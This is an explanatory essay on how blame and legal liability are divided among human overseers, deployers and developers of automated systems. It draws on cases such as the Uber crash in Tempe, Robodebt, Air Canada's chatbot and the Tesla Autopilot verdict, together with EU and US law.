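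In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the aircraft stalled. The cockpit's design made this mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with his control stick. Once the nose was very high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back.

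American news reports focused more on the pilots than on the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also traces the blame to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Regulators do not certify the handover itself, so when it goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

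During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators made the accident much worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge for some of the cooling water, and managers had put up with a clogging pipe for weeks to avoid shutting the reactor down. A presidential commission described these problems but still concluded that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

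Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed its patients, newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests several reasons. The press learned of the accidents only after investigators had spent months tracing them to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and the machine plainly failed to do what its makers intended. An operator is more likely to become a crumple zone when the accident makes headlines at once, the operator had some sign of trouble and the machine worked as designed. Three accidents are too few to establish this, but the pattern fits the best-known death involving a self-driving car.

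### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put her personal phone. Her account was streaming a television show the whole time. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up one second before it and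 began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The investigators also found several failures at Uber. The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other object. Each change erased the record of her movement, so the system never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

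The system calculated 1.2 seconds before the crash that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to hold back hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg, and Uber had designed the system not to brake at full force if doing so would only soften the impact. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radar could interfere with Uber's. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

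Uber relied on the operator to make up for these gaps, but about five months earlier it had made her job harder by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, usually after a report of misconduct, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

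The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The agency states that its investigations do not assign fault or blame, but readers can easily mistake a "probable cause" for a finding of blame.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In a March 2019 letter, Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She was reviewing the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company. She did not explain her conclusion, but she warned that the video of the collision probably gave a false picture of what happened and recommended that an expert work out what the driver should have been able to see. David Shepardson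 of Reuters reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020.

Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television show played on another phone beside her. They argued that Uber should share the blame, because putting her in the car without a second employee made a crash inevitable. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

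Elish, writing before the final report, presented Vasquez as a likely moral crumple zone. The later evidence only partly supports this. Vasquez had enough control to prevent the death, and she chose to watch a show. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that the investigators contradicted themselves. They accepted that people inevitably lose vigilance on a route they have driven dozens of times, then named the person who lost it as the probable cause. His objection would be decisive if Vasquez's mind had wandered while she watched the road, but it is weaker because she started a television show before the drive.

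Even so, a person can deserve the blame she gets while others who also deserve blame escape it. Uber's managers knew that operators used their phones, had cameras they could have used to stop it, and decided to put each operator in the car alone. The Tempe case was unfair mainly because others did not have to answer for the death in criminal court.

### How observers divide the blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people generally blame the machine less than the person. In the first study, 786 Americans read about a car with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a person or a machine. In one story, the main driver headed for a pedestrian, the second driver failed to intervene and the pedestrian died. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each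 driver was and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings were similar, so the researchers combined them.

| Main driver | Second driver | Blame for the main driver | Blame for the second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

In the third row, which matches the arrangement in Tempe, participants blamed the person 16 points more than the machine for the same failure. But they blamed a person who failed to correct a machine no more than one who failed to correct another person. The 16-point gap arose because participants blamed the machine less when a person was there to share the task. Much of the machine's share of the blame disappeared in this experiment, whereas the idea of a crumple zone suggests that it passes to the person.

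Participants were not more lenient toward machines in general. When only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the main driver would have missed, a person got 87 points and a machine 84. A second study, with 779 people, confirmed that the presence of a person mattered. A machine that failed to swerve got 76 points when it drove alone, but 60 when a person monitored it. The pattern did not appear in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

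The researchers could not explain why people excuse the machine. Participants rated both drivers as equally competent, so they were not excusing it for being less capable. Awad and colleagues worry that juries with the same tendency would put too little pressure on manufacturers to make safer cars. Juries may behave differently, though, because jurors hear evidence and argue with one another, whereas the participants each read a short story alone.

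In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. Doctors were safer from liability if they followed advice to give the standard treatment, but they gained no similar protection from rejecting advice to give an unusual treatment and giving the standard one instead.

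Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave mock jurors the case of a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had found the abnormality than if it had missed it too. Telling them how often the system raised false alarms could weaken this effect.

A cautious professional would learn from these results not to disagree with the machine on record. A radiologist who is sure that a flagged shadow is harmless might still order another scan, because if she is wrong, the flag will be evidence against her. The hospital would then lose the benefit of her judgment, and healthy patients would have unnecessary tests. Juries could unintentionally create the same incentive as a bank that punishes errors more heavily when the employee has overruled the system. Showing jurors the system's rate of false alarms is an easy partial remedy.

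### How much does the overseer change?

Observers might judge overseers more fairly if they knew how much influence the overseers had. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer proposed a way to calculate this in *The Responsibility Quantification Model of Human Interaction With Automation* (2020). Their method uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has 0.

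The calculation compares the uncertainty that remains about the outcome (Z) once the machine's output (Y) is known with the total uncertainty about the outcome:

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Suppose the bank's system recommends refusal for half of all applicants. If the employee always follows it, anyone who knows the recommendation also knows the decision. No uncertainty remains, so his share is 0, even though he signs every letter. If he overrules 2% of refusals and 2% of approvals, half of all applicants still get a refusal, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains is:

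−0.02 × log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 × log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

His share is therefore 14%. If he overruled 10% of each, it would be 47%.

A low share can have innocent causes. If the system is much more accurate than the employee, he should nearly always follow it, so he will contribute little however hard he works. But if his share is near zero, the bank can hardly claim that he makes the decisions.

Douer and Meyer's measure is less useful for deciding whether an employee deserves blame, because it captures a person's average causal influence, whereas blame concerns what someone could and should have done in a particular case. An employee who ignored the files and decided by tossing a coin would have a share of 100%. One who read every file closely and agreed with the system each time would have a share of 0, although he could have refused at any point.

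*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022) compared how people judge their own and someone else's contribution to decisions made with an automated system. One participant made the decisions while another watched. The two broadly agreed about how much the decision-maker contributed. But decision-makers tended to attribute bad outcomes more to the system than to their own limitations, and observers took too little account of what the system could do. A manager who only watches may therefore blame an employee for trusting a system that was usually right.

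### Conditions for a fair demand

Overseers who want to escape blame usually say that they lacked control or knowledge. Blaming them is fair only if neither excuse is true. They have real control only if they have the authority to refuse, enough time to use it, and protection from punishment when they do. They also need information about the case and the competence to recognise an error in it, or they cannot know what they are approving.

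The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, asks for much the same things in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The document gives practical guidance and does not interpret the law.

| Condition | Excuse that stands without it | What the EDPS recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | "I had no power to stop it" | A means to override the system, and real freedom to use it |
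| Information | "I could not have known" | Access to what the operator needs to understand and evaluate the decision |
| Time | "I had no chance to look" | Enough time for review, depending on the kind of decision |
| Competence | "I could not have recognised the mistake" | Training, and clear instructions on when to intervene |
| Protection | "It would have cost me my job" | No explicit or implicit consequences for overriding |

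The EDPS guidance adds the condition that operators should have "fitting intentions", such as wanting decisions to be fair. This condition does not belong in the table because it concerns whether oversight works, and an overseer can be fairly blamed even when oversight fails. An overseer with bad intentions makes oversight less effective and is more to blame for the result.

Formal authority to overrule a system is not enough to make it fair to blame someone for the system's mistakes. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could overrule it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear instructions on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overruling it. An adviser who passed on a wrong classification in these conditions could truthfully offer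 four of the five excuses in the table.

Another case is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated demands for money they often did not owe. Staff were supposed to check the demands, but management set targets for the number issued. The EDPS says the staff had the power and understanding to override the system but had the wrong motives. That judgment seems harsh, since management chose the targets, which left little time for review.

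An overseer who fears for his job still has a choice, like Aristotle's captain in the storm. How far the fear excuses him depends on what he risks and what he allows to happen. The threat of dismissal might excuse a clerk who let through a small billing error, but the prospect of an awkward meeting would not excuse a nurse who let through a dose she believed was fatal.

The person must be competent at the whole job, not only at handling a crisis. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that companies automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it well. She concluded, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". No training enables people to watch a reliable machine for hours without losing attention. An operator in Tempe who tried to watch the road but lost attention would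 have had a good excuse, even though she had the authority and time to brake. Google's self-driving car programme concluded that it could not reasonably solve the problem of sudden handovers and changed its approach.

### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The six doctors made the final decisions themselves, but some wanted better information. One radiologist wanted the system to warn him when its reading was less reliable because of features of the scan, such as slice thickness.

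The five finance workers were in a worse position, because the system approved or refused each loan and they had to explain the result to the customer. One said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me". A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations. Only one got a loan, and he could only apologise to the other. Two branch managers had seen refusals based on bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the system had overlooked why these customers went bankrupt, but they had little opportunity to add that context.

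The five people in the management group, who included restaurant staff as well as managers, could often depart from the system's instructions, but doing so had drawbacks. A recruiting director said his team usually followed the AI's recommendation because "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Lee and colleagues call it "accountability-authority asymmetry" when workers have to answer for outcomes that an AI system has largely determined.

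The study is small, and only the finance workers had to justify decisions they had no control over, but their experience helps show what a customer can fairly expect of the loan officer. She can expect him to be polite, pass on what he knows and tell her how to challenge the refusal, but not to give his reasons for it, because he had none. Lee and colleagues recommend giving staff explanations they can relay to customers, including what change would have led to a different result, and a way to correct cases the system has misjudged. A bank that provides neither should at least put the customer in touch with someone who has the authority to reconsider.

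### The case for holding professionals to their duty

Many people would say these conditions are too generous to the overseer. Pilots, doctors and safety drivers know the responsibility they are accepting, and their pay and status often reflect it. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training in which Uber explained its ban on phones. Passengers and patients rely on these professionals to treat the duty as their own, and one who can always blame the software may stop trying. Some evidence supports this concern, since students in simulated cockpits made fewer errors when they had to answer for their performance.

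Someone's agreement to do a job is a good reason to blame them if they knew the risks and had the means to deal with them, but a poor one if their employer hid the risks or changed the job. When Vasquez began her training, two people rode in each car, but Uber later gave her the work of both. Agreeing to an impossible task also doesn't make it possible. Evidence on whether accountability makes people more careful is mixed, as making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on how well they monitored their instruments.

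An overseer who meets all five conditions cannot blame the machine for what he failed to check. Excusing an overseer who does not meet them should not make anyone less careful, provided that the duty passes to whoever withheld the time, information or protection. If it passes to nobody, the critics are right that an excuse makes the next accident more likely. Green's survey of official policies found that oversight rules tend instead to move blame from agencies and vendors to front-line staff.

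If Kiener is right about the lorry driver, an overseer with a good excuse still owes the victim an account of what happened, and he often knows details that nobody else does. He also has a duty to speak up before any harm occurs. An employee who has forty seconds for each file knows he cannot check it properly, and if he signs for months without telling anyone, he shares the blame for the errors that follow. He can fulfil this duty only if someone will listen. After the crash in Tempe, Uber put two people back in each car, fitted cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and gave every employee a way to report a danger and ask for testing to stop.

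## How is responsibility divided among developers, deployers and users?

When Rafaela Vasquez's lawyers argued that Uber should share the blame for the death in Tempe, they implied that blaming Uber would leave less blame for her. When several parties contribute to a harm, people often treat responsibility this way, as a fixed sum that the developer, the deployer and the user (the person who operates the system or relies on its output) must divide among themselves. But each party might instead be fully responsible, however many others are also to blame. The law uses both views, and the choice between them can determine how much a victim receives.

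### A fixed sum or full responsibility for each

Suppose a manager at the bank learns that its AI system is wrongly rejecting self-employed applicants and does nothing. A year later, he discovers that an engineer at the developer had also known and kept quiet. The discovery doesn't change what the manager knew or could have done, so it is hard to see why he should deserve less blame. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued along these lines in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985), denying that one person's responsibility shrinks simply because others are responsible too.

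Another person's conduct can still matter indirectly, by changing what someone could reasonably believe. If the engineer had assured the manager that the fault was fixed, the manager would be less to blame, because he would have had less reason to act. But a misleading test result that was nobody's fault would have excused him just as much, so the excuse doesn't depend on somebody else being to blame.

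Compensation is different because the victim's loss is a fixed sum. If a wrongful refusal costs an applicant 30,000 euros, she should not collect that amount from the developer and then again from the bank. Courts have two main ways to divide compensation. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any responsible party, which can then try to recover the other parties' shares from them.

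The difference matters most when one party cannot pay. Suppose a court finds the developer 70% responsible and the bank 30%, and the developer is bankrupt. Under several liability, the applicant gets only 9,000 euros, all from the bank. Under joint and several liability, the bank owes her the full 30,000. Somebody has to bear the missing 21,000 euros, and the applicant is the only one of the three who did nothing wrong. Banks would still object that a company with a small part in the harm may end up paying for everyone.

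### Counting the changes that would have mattered

A party's causal part in an outcome can be given a number. Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose this score:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this party's act alone. A party whose act did not help cause the outcome scores 0.

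In a hypothetical case, the developer has written an update that will wrongly refuse hundreds of applicants. The bank's rules require both the developer's safety lead and the bank's risk manager to approve the update before it goes live, and both do. Either of them could have stopped it by refusing, with no other change needed, so k is 0 and each scores 1.

Now suppose that either approval is enough, and again both approve. The risk manager could not have stopped the update by refusing, because the safety lead had also approved it. Her refusal would have stopped it only if the safety lead had refused too. That is one other change, so k is 1 and her score is 1/2. The safety lead's score is also 1/2, for the same reason.

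The same reasoning applies to votes. If a proposal needs m votes and gets v, then v − m supporters would have to switch sides before any single vote became decisive, so each supporter scores 1/(v − m + 1).

| Rule | Who approves | k | Score for each approver | Scores added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two people must approve | Both | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Either of two people can approve | Both | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
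| Majority of eleven | Six | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Majority of eleven | All eleven | 5 | 1/6 | About 1.8 |

The totals vary, so this score doesn't divide a fixed sum. The score falls when more people than necessary support a decision. Some philosophers would reverse the first two rows, because each approver does everything required to release the update when either approval is enough, but only part of it when both are needed.

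Trying to keep everyone's score low would also lead a bank to choose a less safe approval rule. If ten people could each release an update alone and all ten approved a bad one, each would score 1/10. If all ten had to approve, each would score 1, but any one of them could stop the update. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure.

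*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) instead uses the Shapley value, a standard method for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. If an update needs the signatures of the developer and at least one of two bank managers, and all three sign, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the developer 1 and each manager 1/2. Each person's Shapley value here is the fraction of possible signing orders in which their signature completes the approval. The developer's does so in four of the six orders and each manager's in one, so the values are 2/3 for the developer and 1/6 for each manager.

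These values add up to 1, so they are convenient for splitting a bill, but they can only be used to compare people within a single case. Chockler and Halpern's scores can be compared across cases, which is more useful for judging whether an approver at one bank was as decisive as one at another.

Neither number depends on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given their beliefs before they acted. In their example, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots a prisoner. Only one marksman has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

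If the risk manager knew that her approval was necessary and thought there was a 5% chance that the update would do harm, her degree of blame is 0.05. But if a test report she should have read put the chance at 80%, a lawyer could argue for 0.8. Which figure to use depends on what she had a duty to find out, and the calculation doesn't determine that.

The definitions deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, and they also ignore power and profit. A junior employee who would lose her job by refusing gets the same score as a director who wrote the approval rules and earns a bonus from the release. The basic score also ignores the size of a contribution. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses only under the combined load, each scores 1 because either could have prevented the collapse. Many people would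 still hold the first person more responsible, and Chockler and Halpern propose adding weights to the formula to reflect such differences.

American courts often hold a wrongdoer liable for the full harm even when somebody else also caused it. In Chockler and Halpern's example, two children throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but under joint and several liability the owner can collect the full $100 from whichever child has money.

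People can also be responsible for different features of the same outcome. Braham and van Hees call this fragmented responsibility in *Voids or Fragmentation*. The developer may be responsible for how the system scores self-employed applicants, and the bank for treating a low score as final. European law on AI mostly assigns duties this way.

### Separate duties in European law

The EU's AI Act gives developers and deployers of high-risk systems different tasks. Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the developer's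 instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents.

Under these articles, neither company can excuse its failure by pointing to the other's. If the developer provides no way to override a refusal and the bank gives its employee forty seconds per file, both have broken their duties. Each could be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But neither article expressly requires anyone to measure how many wrong recommendations the overseers catch, which was Ben Green's main demand of policies like this.

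These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. As of December 2026, the AI Act therefore doesn't oblige the bank to give its overseer the time or training he would need for the demand on him to be fair.

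An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to the bank. Article 22 restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It permits them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

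A bank might argue that its system only produces a score and an employee decides, while the scoring company might argue that the bank decides. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it worked, but withheld the weights used in the calculation as a trade secret.

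The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the score was produced. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

The ruling makes the scoring company responsible for the score, but the bank keeps its own duties. The bank also has a harder time avoiding Article 22 with a nominal human check, because if an employee nearly always follows the score, that is evidence the bank draws strongly on it. Courts still have to decide how much influence a score must have for Article 22 to apply. A bank that treats the score as one factor among many may fall outside the ruling, and applicants can rarely see how much weight the score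 had.

If she suffers loss because the companies breached the GDPR, Article 82 entitles her to compensation. Where several companies are involved in the same data processing and are responsible for the damage, each is liable to her for all of it, so she does not have to work out how much each contributed. A company that pays her in full can then recover the others' shares from them.

### Defective software and a missing directive

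The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

The directive comes close to holding each party fully responsible. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a developer whose defective diagnostic system injures a patient cannot reduce what it owes her by showing that the hospital also made a mistake. The developer may owe less if the injured person was at fault, so a user who ignores a clear warning can lose some or all of the compensation.

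The directive also addresses part of Andreas Matthias's argument about learning machines. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release, and the developer remains liable for faults that arise from updates under its control. If the technology's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult for the patient to prove, a court can presume the defect once she shows that it is likely. The developer can still escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but only in countries that keep this defence.

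The directive does not help the refused loan applicant, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not purely financial loss. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped victims of other kinds of harm to sue companies at fault. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, courts could have presumed the causal link. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Outside data protection law, the applicant must mostly rely on national rules, which may require her to prove what went wrong inside software she cannot inspect.

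### An airline that blamed its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that explained this policy.

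Moffatt took Air Canada to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which decides small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, it held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including roughly 651 in damages.

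The airline also suggested that Moffatt should have followed the link, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a company's website against another. The deployer therefore bore the whole loss. Whoever built the chatbot played no part in the case, and whether Air Canada could recover the money from a supplier would depend on their contract. The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough to apply to other cases. A company chooses to let a chatbot answer customers on its behalf, and it can check those answers against its own policy far more easily than customers can.

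Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used cannot defend themselves by claiming that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault.

AB 316 is narrower than its description suggests. It prevents defendants from shifting part of the responsibility to the AI system, which cannot pay damages, but a jury can still divide responsibility among people and organisations. The law does not make anyone strictly liable, and a developer can still argue that what its system did was unforeseeable.

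### The driver's 67% and Tesla's 33%

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury divided responsibility between Tesla and the driver, George McGee. On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

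McGee admitted he was wrong to be distracted, and he settled separately. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla refused an offer to settle for $60 million, and that many similar cases had been dismissed or settled before trial. In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jurors decided that the way Tesla had designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make the driver inattentive.

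The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla owed only its 33%, or about $42.6 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* divides this into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have pursued Tesla for the rest, which matters because few drivers can pay two-thirds of $129 million.

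The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, so the verdict used both pictures of responsibility. The jurors divided the loss as a fixed sum, but they also punished Tesla for its own conduct. That punishment was several times Tesla's share of the loss, even though the driver's share was larger than Tesla's. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, Tesla and McGee would each score 1 if either a better system or an attentive driver would have been enough to prevent the crash. The jury's percentages must therefore reflect something else, presumably how badly each had behaved.

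Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. It argued that carmakers do not "insure the world against harm" caused by reckless drivers, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do. If he is right, the driver's carelessness does not excuse Tesla, because Tesla helped cause it. In February 2026, Bloom ruled that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

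The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026). They argued that large awards discourage useful innovation and that Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the limit is based on Tesla's $42.6 million share, it would be about $128 million, and the punitive award would fall by $72 million. If it is based on the victims' whole loss, it would be $387 million, and the award would not fall. The way the jurors divided the loss could therefore also affect how much Tesla must pay in punitive damages.

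A Florida senator proposed a bill to limit liability in future cases for companies that make advanced driving systems, but it stalled in committee in March 2026.

### Promises from the developers

Lawsuits like this one begin after somebody is hurt. The main recent federal attempt to give American AI developers duties before then is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

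On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors should be in place a month before there are standards to audit against.

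The teams and auditors could make responsibility clearer inside each company. If a safety team warns about a system and executives release it anyway, the executives will find it harder to say they did not know. But the commitments are voluntary, and the companies hire the auditors who will judge them. An auditor holds a company accountable, by Mark Bovens's definition, only if the company must explain itself and may face consequences. The accord also covers only a few large companies, most of them developers. It would not govern how the bank uses a model or help a refused applicant get compensation.

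### Who answered for Robodebt?

When a government deploys a bad system, the people harmed often help fund the compensation through their taxes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, the state paid a large amount, but few individuals faced consequences. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, but it automated judgments that staff had previously made after investigating by hand.

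The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six. She truthfully reported no income for those six months. The system attributed 1,000 dollars of income to her in every fortnight of the year and calculated that she owed money. Unless she could disprove this, the government demanded repayment.

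Before Robodebt, staff usually looked for better evidence from employers and others, and averaged income only as a last resort. The new scheme skipped that search. It wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019, and The New Daily (2026) reports that some went without food or took their own lives. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*).

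The state has paid for the scheme, but that doesn't show which officials and ministers were at fault. It cancelled the debts and refunded the money it had collected, and victims received about 112 million Australian dollars in an earlier settlement, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved another 475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of 3,800 dollars each. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion dollars.

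Two bodies investigated individuals after the Royal Commission. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of public servants, found that 12 people had broken their code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission, five officials and one minister.

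| Who | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services | Serious corrupt conduct: misled another department about the scheme in 2015 | Already retired; no referral for prosecution |
| Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services | Serious corrupt conduct: misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Already retired; no referral for prosecution |
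| Kathryn Campbell, former head of Human Services | 12 breaches of the code; no corrupt conduct | Named publicly; no sanction possible after leaving office |
| Renée Leon, a later head of the same department | 13 breaches of the code | Named publicly; no sanction possible after leaving office |
| Four officials still in their jobs in 2024 | Breaches of the code | Recommended sanctions included reprimands, fines and demotions; one retired first |
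| Scott Morrison, social services minister in 2015 | No corrupt conduct | None |

The two results in Campbell's case are compatible because the bodies asked different questions. The first found that she had failed to take due care, for example by not ensuring that the department sought legal advice in 2017. The second looked for corrupt conduct and noted that even serious maladministration is often not corrupt.

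Wilson's conduct was particularly damaging because it misled the Ombudsman, one of the bodies meant to hold the departments to account. Wilson did not disclose the full facts about the scheme's legal basis to the Ombudsman's investigation, which concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The government resumed the scheme and continued it until the Solicitor-General advised in 2019 that parts of it were unlawful. An ombudsman can judge a system only on the available evidence, so an official who conceals evidence can lead an ombudsman to endorse an unlawful system.

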